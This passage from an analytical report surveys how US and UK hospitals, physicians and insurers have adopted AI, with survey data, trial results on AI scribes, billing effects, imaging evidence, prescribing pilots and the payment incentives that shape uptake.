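| Urban | 35.5 | 28.9 |
| Rural | 25.4 | 18.2 |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 38.5 | 29.2 |
| Independent | 16.3 | 15.0 |

Use of predictive AI was even more uneven. In the same survey, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it in their EHR, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

These groups overlap, since rural hospitals are often small and large hospitals are often teaching hospitals. Richwine and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic mattered in 2025 when the others in their data stayed the same. The next table gives the results in percentage points. A figure of 24 in the first row means that a hospital in a system was 24 points more likely to use predictive AI than an otherwise similar independent one.

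| Comparison, 2025 | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| System member vs. independent | +24 | +16 |
| Epic vs. other EHR suppliers | +21 | +20 |
| Large vs. small | +14 | +9 |
| Top fifth by operating margin vs. the rest | +13 | +11 |
| Critical access hospital vs. other | −8 | −3 (could be chance) |
| Most deprived fifth of areas vs. the rest | −6 | −6 |

Critical access hospitals are small, mostly remote hospitals with a special status in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Being rural did not by itself make a measurable difference to whether a hospital had AI. A rural hospital that belongs to a hospital system and uses Epic is about as likely to have AI as a similar urban one, so the gap between rural and urban hospitals in the 2024 table probably comes from differences in size, independence and software supplier.

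Richwine and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be narrowing the divide between richer and poorer hospitals, because some of the gaps are smaller than for predictive AI. The evidence is weak, since most of the differences between the two columns were not statistically significant.

In 2024, 6.5% of for-profit hospitals had generative AI in their electronic health record, but 51% planned to add it within a year. By 2025 they were about as likely to use generative AI as otherwise similar government-owned hospitals, though for-profit hospitals with AI reported about four fewer uses.

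### The EHR supplier

In 2024, 49% of hospitals with an Epic EHR used generative AI within it, compared with 16% of Oracle's customers, 14% of Meditech's and 3% of CPSI's, which are mainly small hospitals. These figures exclude AI tools that hospitals run separately from their EHR, which favors suppliers that build AI into their own product. But Epic's customers were still 20 percentage points ahead in 2025, when the survey counted generative AI of any kind.

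Some of Epic's lead may be unrelated to its software. Epic's customers may have larger technology budgets and more specialist staff, and the regression can adjust only for what the survey and hospitals' accounts record, such as size and operating margin.

Hospitals get some AI tools mainly from their EHR supplier and others mainly from elsewhere. Among hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, 77% rely only on their EHR supplier. Among those that use chatbots to communicate with patients, 83% rely only on other sources, as do 73% of those that use AI to help read scans. This makes sense because a draft reply has to draw on the patient's record and appear where the doctor already answers messages, while software for reading scans can work from the images.

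Hospitals rely more on outside companies for generative AI than for predictive AI. Of the hospitals that use generative AI, 85% get some from an outside company and 61% get some from their EHR supplier. Of those that use predictive AI, 68% get some from an outside company and 74% from their EHR supplier. About half of the hospitals that use AI also report using tools they developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them.

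Hospitals that use their EHR supplier's AI report 2.5 more uses of AI than otherwise similar hospitals that don't. This may be because a hospital can switch on another feature of its existing software more easily than it can buy and connect a new product. It may also be because hospitals that want to use AI widely look for tools from many sources, including their EHR supplier.

### Testing models on a hospital's own patients

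A model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* explains that a model's accuracy depends on the patients and records it learned from. Any bias in those records can carry over into its predictions. Hospitals can check for these problems by running the model on their own past patients' records.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital tests a sepsis model on 10,000 past patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis. The model flags 150 of those 200, a sensitivity of 75%. It also flags 900 patients who never developed sepsis, so one alert in seven is correct. To test for bias, the hospital repeats these calculations for separate groups, such as men and women, and looks for large differences.

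Most hospitals that use predictive AI do some testing, but many don't test all of their models. A Health Affairs study by Nong and colleagues, based on the 2023 survey, found that 61% of these hospitals tested for accuracy and 44% for bias, McDill reports. The 44% appears to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models for bias, and 73% tested at least a few. According to Everson and colleagues, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% tested most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after introducing them.

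A third of the hospitals using predictive AI did none of these three things consistently in 2024. Of that third, 28% already had generative AI in their EHR. Generative AI is harder to test than predictive AI because a summary or a letter can be wrong in many ways. The 2025 questionnaire also asks about testing generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues don't report the answers.

Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high margins, belonged to a system or had built the models themselves, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely, which more money wouldn't easily fix. If a hospital sees 20 cases of sepsis a year and the model catches 15 of them, the model's true sensitivity could plausibly be between 53% and 89%. With so few cases,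 the hospital couldn't reliably compare the model's accuracy across groups of patients. Small hospitals could pool their data, or rely on tests from hospitals with similar patients.

### Patients of smaller and poorer hospitals

Patients of independent hospitals are much less likely to be somewhere that uses well-tested predictive AI. Among hospitals that used it in 2024, 76% of those in systems tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent ones. Combining these rates with the adoption rates gives a rough picture of all hospitals:

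| Predictive AI in 2024 | In a system | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Used, with most or all models tested for accuracy | 65% | 15% |
| Used, without reporting that much testing | 21% | 22% |
| Not used | 14% | 63% |

The second row is almost the same for both groups. Independent hospitals that use AI test it less, but so few use it that their patients are no more likely than others to encounter a poorly tested model. The main difference is that most patients at independent hospitals encounter no predictive model.

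Whether those patients are worse off depends on the model. Some could die without an accurate sepsis warning, but if the model mostly raises false alarms, not having it could save nurses time. The hospital survey doesn't record patient outcomes, so we can't tell from it which case is more common.

The gap for poor areas is smaller. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were about six percentage points less likely to use AI in 2025 than otherwise similar hospitals elsewhere. Patients may face a larger gap, because the regression adjusts for hospital size and margins, and hospitals in poor areas may be smaller and have lower margins. Hospitals with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, were about as likely to use AI as comparable hospitals.

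### Physicians

In early 2026, 72% of American physicians used AI in their practice for at least one purpose, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The survey listed 17 uses and asked physicians which they "currently incorporate" into their practice. It set no minimum frequency, so occasional users count.

The American Medical Association's own headline figure of 81% includes the 9% of physicians who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offers, yet the summary describes all 81% as current users. The 2024 results have the same problem. The association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025) reported that 66% of physicians used AI, but the newer report splits this into 48% who named a use and 18% who were unsure.

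| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what their practice offers | not asked | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

By the stricter measure, use grew by 24 percentage points between late 2024 and early 2026, not the 15 implied by the headlines. Some of that growth may come from doctors learning that software they already had contains AI. The 2026 survey also listed two more uses of AI than before and included some partly completed questionnaires.

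Physicians most often used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, and the share who did so tripled from 13% to 39%. Thirty percent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visits. Seventeen percent used it for assistive diagnosis.

A hospital can have AI documentation software that many of its doctors don't use. In 2025, 73% of hospitals had ambient documentation, but a few months later only 28% of physicians used AI for the most similar task in the medical association's survey. The two surveys cover different workplaces, since only about a quarter of the physicians said they practiced in a hospital. Still, many hospitals have probably bought the software for only some of their doctors, or have doctors who don't use it.

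Only about a quarter of the mostly small healthcare businesses in BTOS say they use AI. The rate for physicians is much higher, partly because many work in larger organizations and partly because a doctor can use a chatbot or medical search engine without the practice's manager knowing.

Evidence on nurses and insurers is weaker. A third of hospitals use AI to summarize patients' charts for handovers between nurses, but that figure doesn't measure how many nurses use the summaries. The hospital and physician surveys don't cover insurers.

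### Use without the employer

In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, 2026) surveyed public-sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven European Union countries. They asked workers whether they had used AI at work and whether their organization had adopted it. The table shows the answers from healthcare and public health workers. The respondent numbers are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

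| Region | Respondents | Have used AI at work | Say their organization has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 250 | 58% | 33% |
| European Union | 90 | 66% | 12% |
| South Africa | 210 | 88% | 59% |
| United States | 120 | 75% | 38% |

Individual use is higher than organizational adoption in all four places, and in the European Union it is more than five times as high. Much of this gap comes from chatbots, which anyone can open in a browser without waiting for their employer to buy them. Across all the professions in the survey, workers used generative AI mostly for emails, documents and reports, and least for dealing directly with the public.

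The gap probably overstates how much health workers use AI without their employers' knowledge. The figures for individual use include people who tried AI and stopped. Workers may also not know what their organization has adopted. A nurse, for example, can respond to a sepsis alert without knowing that a model produced it. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. These people may be unusually comfortable with new technology, which would raise individual use more than organizational adoption. The researchers also didn't weight the answers, so the rates don't represent all health workers in any of these places. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole 54-point gap in the European Union.

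Privacy is the main concern when clinicians use AI tools that their employer did not provide. A hospital that buys a tool can negotiate what the supplier does with patients' data, while a doctor who pastes a letter into a free chatbot accepts its consumer terms. In the medical association's 2026 survey of American physicians, 71% were concerned about patient privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provides.

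### General practice in Britain

British family doctors (GPs) have taken up AI scribes quickly. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of 598 GPs, found that 40% used one. The paper describes the software as spreading "without clear regulation and implementation guidance".

Another 23% of the GPs had used a scribe but stopped, more than a third of those who had ever tried one. Counting everyone who had ever used a scribe would put adoption at 63%, more than one and a half times the rate of current use. Users switched the scribe on for anywhere from 5% to all of their consultations. GPs with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the true rate could be lower.

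## Which uses of AI have spread in medicine, and what have they done?

The most common uses of AI in American medicine are answering medical questions, drafting notes and preparing bills. The best evidence that AI improves care comes from a less common use, reading breast scans. In trials, note-writing software saved doctors a little time and made them feel less exhausted, but insurers and hospitals disagree about whether it makes care more expensive.

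### Ambient documentation

An AI scribe usually records the visit through a phone. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a language model drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Some products don't keep the recording, so a hospital can't later check the note against what people said, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

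The share of physicians using AI for documentation or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to the American Medical Association survey that GAO cites. That is still far below the 73% of hospitals that had such software in 2025.

*NEJM AI* published two randomized trials in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to three groups for two months. One group received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another received a rival product, Nabla, and the third worked as before.

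The other trial gave Abridge's software to 66 clinicians at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The clinicians started in three waves, in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison group (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The burnout result in the table comes from a review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

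| | Nabla, UCLA | DAX Copilot, UCLA | Abridge, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often clinicians used it | 29.5% of visits | 33.5% of visits | 71% of notes (median) |
| Time spent on notes | −9.5% | −1.7% (could be chance) | −20 minutes a day |
| Exhaustion or burnout score | −0.23 on a scale of 0 to 4 (could be chance) | −0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.44 on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The time savings are small. If a note used to take five minutes, Nabla's 9.5% saving is about half a minute. The Wisconsin figure is for an eight-hour day and excludes the most extreme 0.5% of measurements, though including them would barely change it.

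Doctors' well-being seems to depend on more than saving time. DAX Copilot saved no measurable time, yet exhaustion fell at least as much among its users as among Nabla's. In interviews, Wisconsin clinicians said they could concentrate on the patient and felt less mental strain. But clinicians in both trials knew whether they had the software, and people pleased to get a new tool may answer surveys more positively. The Wisconsin trial also enrolled only clinicians willing to use the software.

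In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% (37 of 66) to 35.4% (23 of 65), a change large enough to matter to a clinic. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the randomized result in the table.

A larger study in JAMA in 2026 followed more than 1,800 AI scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five American institutions. Documentation time fell by 16 minutes a day, or 10%, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Total time in the health record fell by only 13 minutes, so users apparently spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the record. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. The study did not randomly assign clinicians to use the scribe, and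 frequent users may differ from the rest.

Scribes may do little to reduce work in the evening. The JAMA study found no significant change in work outside normal hours. The Wisconsin trial found a reduction, but excluding the most extreme 3% of measurements shrank it to 11 minutes a day, a difference that could have been due to chance.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson and colleagues, 2025) reports that burnout among 263 surveyed clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. This result is frequently cited, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

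*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, covers 13 studies of AI scribes and rates the evidence on documentation time as low-certainty. The average effect on burnout is favorable, but the prediction intervals, which estimate the range of results to expect in a new setting, include zero. A hospital that buys a scribe could therefore see no improvement in burnout.

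AI scribes also make mistakes. UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, an AI model rated almost 8,000 notes an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. That model may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the notes, so its ratings are weaker evidence than a check by doctors.

The clearest saving comes from replacing human scribes. UW Health used to pay for remote scribes for 250 clinicians. After it expanded its use of Abridge, an AI scribe, only 35 clinicians still used human scribes, and costs fell by $4.4 million, according to Afshar and Baumann. A hospital that never used human scribes can't save money this way.

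### Do scribes raise medical bills?

American doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels of complexity, and higher levels pay more. The level depends on either the medical decisions documented in the note or the length of the visit. A doctor might treat a patient's cough and adjust a blood pressure drug, but forget to write down the adjustment. If an AI scribe records both, the same visit may qualify for a higher level. The difference is typically $10 to $40, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*.

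Three estimates of the extra revenue per clinician differ by a factor of six:

| Source | Extra revenue per month | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA study, five institutions | $167 | More visits |
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | $254 | More visits and higher billing per visit |
| One health system using Suki, a scribe | $1,004 | Higher billing levels |

The UCSF estimate comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which compared 698 physicians with access to a scribe and 867 without, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to set fees. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. The Suki figure comes from a report on that company's customers, cited in Peterson Health Technology Institute's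 *Administrative AI* (2026), so it may reflect an unusually successful case.

Most of the UCSF increase seems to come from seeing more patients. Billing rose by 0.04 RVUs per visit, and the physicians averaged roughly 10 visits a week in the data, so higher billing per visit explains about 0.4 of the weekly increase of 1.81 RVUs. Adopters also had 0.8 more visits a week, which can account for the rest.

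The increase of 0.04 RVUs is worth about $1.30 per visit. Americans make around a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so if every doctor used a scribe with the same effect, annual spending would rise by $1.3 billion at Medicare's rates. With the current 28% of physicians using scribes, the increase would be closer to $360 million. Private insurers pay more than Medicare, and newer scribes that also suggest billing codes could have larger effects.

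Insurers' estimates are higher. In *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, attributes about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationwide to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that in September 2026 the association put its cost at about $942 million over two years.

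The association's main example is anemia after childbirth. Some hospitals recorded far more cases without giving as much treatment as insurers would expect if more women were ill. An earlier analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, linked $22 million of maternity spending to one secondary diagnosis code. These findings are reasonable evidence that billing changed more than patients' health did. They are weaker evidence of AI's role, which the association infers from patterns in the claims.

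Trilliant Health, a data company, studied six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits by established patients that were billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group, scribes became common only toward the end of the period, and billing rules changed in 2021. In a separate analysis, Trilliant found that the share billed at the second-highest level alone rose by 6.5 points across physician offices between 2018 and 2023, so much of the rise probably would have happened without scribes.

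Hospitals and vendors offer other explanations. LaPointe reports that vendors think their tools correct years of incomplete documentation. The American Hospital Association points to changes in coding rules, and notes that insurers also have a history of adding diagnoses. Medicare's advisers linked that practice to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans in 2025.

Some evidence from Wisconsin supports the vendors. Professional coders helped score 6,110 notes on how well they matched the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with AI averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. More accurate bills can still be higher, though, and insurers will pass the cost on in premiums.

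Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expects medical costs for employers to rise by 9% next year, and that PwC names AI documentation as one of the largest drivers. The UCSF result is hard to reconcile with this, because even $1.3 billion is only about 0.03% of American health spending, which exceeds $5 trillion a year. Either hospital coding software has a much larger effect than scribes in doctors' offices, or PwC's sources overstate the role of AI.

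### Coding software and prior authorization

After a visit, a medical coder translates the note into standard codes for diagnoses and services. Software that suggests codes for the coder to approve is common, and newer products assign some codes without a person. GAO cites one developer's claim that its product was more than 95% accurate and saved a five-hospital system over $1 million a year in emergency department coding costs. GAO notes that few independent studies have tested such tools.

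Hospitals have quickly adopted AI for billing. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, according to a federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). In a survey by American insurance regulators published in 2025, 84% of 93 health insurers said they used AI for some purpose.

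Some insurers respond to higher bills by "downcoding", or paying for a lower level of visit than the doctor billed. Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that these insurers use algorithms to find doctors who bill more high-level visits than their peers. A general cut in payments could also hurt small and rural practices that never bought a scribe. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn downcoding policies after complaints, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

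**Prior authorization** is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. A doctor's office has to find out whether the insurer requires approval, collect evidence from the patient's record and send a request. The rules vary between insurers. Of more than 5,000 procedures that need approval from at least one of four large insurers, only 3% need it from all four. Doctors can use AI to fill in forms and draft appeals, and insurers can use it to sort and assess requests.

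Each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, according to estimates Peterson cites. If AI halved the cost per round but the average request went through three rounds instead of one, total costs would rise by 50%. Participants at Peterson's workshop called such exchanges "bot wars". The institute found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost of a claim once the price of the software is included.

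In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, doctors and patients appeal only 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. Software that makes appeals easy could help some patients get care that insurers wrongly refused. It could also lead to more unjustified appeals, which would lower the success rate.

There is little independent evidence on denials. Holmgren and colleagues found that doctors with scribes had about the same share of claims denied as other doctors. Optum, which belongs to the same company as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals in a drug authorization pilot with Cleveland Clinic, but these are the company's own figures from one pilot. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but the federal government is now testing an AI-assisted version for a few services with a high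 risk of waste.

### Imaging and other diagnostic tools

By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most are software that marks possible problems on a scan, measures organs or moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. The list covers products that companies are allowed to sell, including new versions of old ones, so it does not show how often doctors use them.

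The best-known attempt to measure the use of AI in medicine is a 2024 study in *NEJM AI* by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*. They searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes created for AI. Only 16 AI procedures had such codes, and two of them had more than 10,000 claims. Software that assesses coronary artery disease had about 67,000 claims, and software that looks for diabetic eye disease had about 15,000. Use was more likely in richer areas, metropolitan areas and areas with academic medical centers.

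The study is now out of date, and its method also misses a lot of AI use. A hospital that subscribes to stroke-flagging software usually can't bill an insurer separately for each scan, so its use of the software produces no insurance claim.

Company figures suggest that use of the leading product has grown since. HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, told investors in 2025 that doctors had used it for about 132,000 patients worldwide in the previous year. That is about twice the number of coronary claims in the whole study, though the study covered only the United States. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 17% of physicians used AI for assistive diagnosis of any kind.

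Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that medical AI works. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group, with 44% fewer readings.

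Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some tumors would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, since screening missed them or they grew quickly. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that 1.55 of these cancers appeared per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that radiologists could do far fewer readings without a noticeable increase in the number of dangerous cancers missed. American clinics would save less work, because most mammograms there are already read by only one radiologist.

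Evidence from one kind of imaging may not apply to others. The meta-analysis on workload rates the certainty of the evidence for imaging AI as very low, and one study it covers found that software for detecting abnormalities gave doctors more work.

AI warnings about hospital patients are much more common than AI diagnosis, and 70% of hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' risks. The evidence on these warnings is mixed. Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that a widely used sepsis model from Epic missed two thirds of cases at one medical center. In a 2022 study of another system, TREWS, patients were less likely to die when staff responded to its alert within three hours. That study wasn't randomized, and staff may respond faster to patients who are easier to treat.

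### Answering medical questions

OpenEvidence, a search engine for doctors, uses a language model to write answers with references. The company says that more than 40% of American physicians use it every day. That would be surprising, because only 39% of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey used any AI, even occasionally, to summarize research and standards of care. Some doctors may not think of a search engine as AI. More likely, the company's figure includes doctors who have used the product but don't use it daily.

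OpenAI and Anthropic both launched health products in January 2026. ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot, and a separate version of ChatGPT is for hospitals. Claude for Healthcare connects Anthropic's models to sources such as diagnosis codes and Medicare's coverage rules, so staff can use it to prepare prior authorization requests. Some Claude subscribers can also connect their own health records. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, which would make asking chatbots health questions by far the most common medical use of AI.

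Giving doctors access to a good model doesn't guarantee better decisions. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored about 92% by itself. Many doctors may have lacked practice with the model or stuck with their first opinion.

A tool that gives advice without being asked may work better. At 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, software built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' records during the visit and warned them of possible errors. Korom and colleagues (2025), who included OpenAI staff, compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' outcomes did not clearly differ.

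Members of the public had more trouble. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,300 British adults to use either a chatbot or their usual sources, such as a search engine, to identify the medical problem in written scenarios and decide what to do. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group. These users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing information from users.

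### Prescriptions without a doctor

In a pilot that began in early 2026, Utah lets software from Doctronic, an AI company, renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers nearly 200 common medicines and excludes drugs such as opioid painkillers. A patient answers questions about symptoms and side effects, and the software either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. According to news reports at the launch, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software worked alone.

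New prescriptions are a bigger step, because the software has to decide what is wrong with a patient. On October 5, 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin, and oversight loosens in stages, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

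| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Five hundred cases are enough to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious error once in 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. A test of that size may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but would be weak for heart medicines. Neither pilot has yet produced good public evidence on patients' health.

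### Spread and strength of evidence

The table lists uses from most to least widespread. The last column ranks the evidence that each use benefits patients or clinicians, with 1 as the strongest. Both rankings involve judgement, since no single survey covers every use.

| Use | Sign of spread | Best evidence | Evidence rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions | 230 million people a week (company figure) | Randomized trial found no benefit | 6 |
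| Clinicians' questions | 39% of physicians | Fewer errors at clinics in Nairobi | 3 |
| Documentation | 28% of physicians, 73% of hospitals | Two randomized trials | 2 |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% of hospitals | Mixed results from observational studies | 4 |
| Billing and prior authorization | 61% of hospitals with predictive AI | Small pilots and company figures | 5 |
| Imaging and diagnosis | 17% of physicians | Randomized trial with over 100,000 women | 1 |
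| Prescribing without a doctor | Two pilots in Utah | No good evidence yet | 7 |

The rankings by use and by strength of evidence differ most for imaging and for patients' questions. Imaging has the best trial but few users, and that trial supports only one way of screening for one disease. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before researchers had shown that they help the public make better medical decisions. Documentation ranks near the top on both, but its trials measured how doctors felt and how long they spent on notes, not patients' health.

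## Why does healthcare take up some kinds of AI quickly and others slowly?

American healthcare has adopted AI for notes, billing and medical questions within a few years, but few doctors use it for diagnosis. Money is probably the main reason. A practice usually keeps the gains from software that cuts paperwork or brings in revenue, while the savings from software that prevents illness often go to an insurer. However, some organizations that would keep those savings themselves have also been slow to use new technology.

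### Five explanations

Before ChatGPT came out, economists were already asking why healthcare lagged in adopting AI. In *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?*, a 2022 article for the Brookings Institution, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis named four barriers: doctors can't easily inspect how an algorithm reaches its predictions, patient data are hard to obtain, regulation is complex, and the people who would have to change their work may gain little from doing so.

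Their evidence came from job advertisements that asked for AI skills, which were rarer in healthcare than in most industries. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues rely on the same research when they write in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a conference volume, that healthcare has lagged. Goldfarb is one of those colleagues, so the chapter is not independent confirmation. Job advertisements are now a poor measure of AI adoption, because a hospital can switch on AI in its electronic health record system without hiring anyone.

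Later growth in adoption casts doubt on the first barrier, the difficulty of inspecting algorithms. Language models are at least as hard to inspect as the older algorithms, yet about three quarters of hospitals used generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. The need for data is also a weaker barrier now, because startups can rent models instead of training their own. The argument about incentives has held up best.

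The table splits regulation from liability and adds the work of reorganizing a hospital, which gives five explanations in all.

| Explanation | Tools that should spread first |
|---|---|
| Payment | Those whose buyer keeps the gains |
| Regulation | Those that need no clearance from the FDA |
| Liability | Those whose output a clinician checks before it can do harm |
| Data | Those that need little of the patient's record |
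| Organization | Those that change one person's work at a time |

An AI scribe meets all or nearly all of the five conditions, so its success can't show which conditions matter. Software that reads scans and software that predicts inpatients' risks are more informative because each meets only some of the conditions.

### Who pays and who gains

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays for each visit, test or procedure. Under capitation, it pays a fixed sum per patient for a period, however much care the patient needs. Under pay-for-performance, it pays for each service and then adjusts the amount for quality or spending. Fee-for-service still dominates in the United States, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's account of a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. Fee-for-service discourages organizations from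 buying tools that would reduce the number of visits.

AI that saves time can also reduce a doctor's income. HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, describes a doctor who bills by time and whose average visit shrinks from 30 minutes to 15 because of AI. The doctor earns much less per visit and has to see another patient in the time saved to make up the difference.

Payment can favor the less valuable tool, as an example with invented figures shows. A group practice with 50 doctors can buy either of two products for $150,000 a year. The first, a scribe from the invented documentation company Wrenfield, saves each doctor enough time for one more visit a week over 46 weeks, or 2,300 extra visits in total. An insurer pays $100 per visit, of which the practice spends $20 on supplies and support staff. The extra visits bring in $184,000 after those costs, so the practice gains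 $34,000 after paying for the scribe.

The second product analyzes heart tracings that 10,000 patients have anyway, and the practice pays $15 for each analysis. It finds 100 people with early heart failure, who each have two extra visits and take drugs that cost $300. As a result, ten of them each avoid a $20,000 hospital stay. The insurer saves $200,000 on hospital care and spends $50,000 on the visits and drugs. The practice makes $16,000 on the visits but can't bill for the analyses, which cost $150,000, so it loses $134,000.

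| Gain or loss per year | Scribe | Diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, under fee-for-service | +$34,000 | −$134,000 |
| Insurer, under fee-for-service | −$230,000 | +$150,000 |
| Practice, under capitation | −$150,000 | +$16,000 |

The last row assumes that the practice pays for its patients' drugs and hospital stays out of its fixed sum, and that its doctors go home earlier when the scribe saves them time. The scribe could still be worth buying if it kept one or two doctors from quitting.

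Most practices have contracts with several insurers that pay in different ways. If 30% of this practice's patients were under capitation and the rest under fee-for-service, it would lose $89,000 on the diagnostic tool. It would break even only if about 89% were under capitation. PHTI's participants similarly said that redesigning care is impractical if only a minority of patients have the right kind of insurance.

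A fee for the analysis would solve the practice's problem. At $13.40 per patient, the practice would break even and the insurer would still save $16,000. At $20, the practice would gain $66,000 and the insurer would lose $50,000. The practice would also make $5 on each additional patient, giving it a reason to run the software on people too young and healthy to benefit. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that the current ways of evaluating, regulating and paying for AI favor uses that raise the total cost of care.

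### How billing codes work

Before an insurer pays separately for an AI tool, the service usually needs a billing code, the insurer has to agree to cover it, and someone has to set a price. FDA clearance allows a company to sell the tool but guarantees none of these. The FDA had authorized 1,357 AI-enabled devices by the end of September 2025, and insurers were paying for very few of them, according to Palmer (2026), in *Who will pay for AI in health care?*

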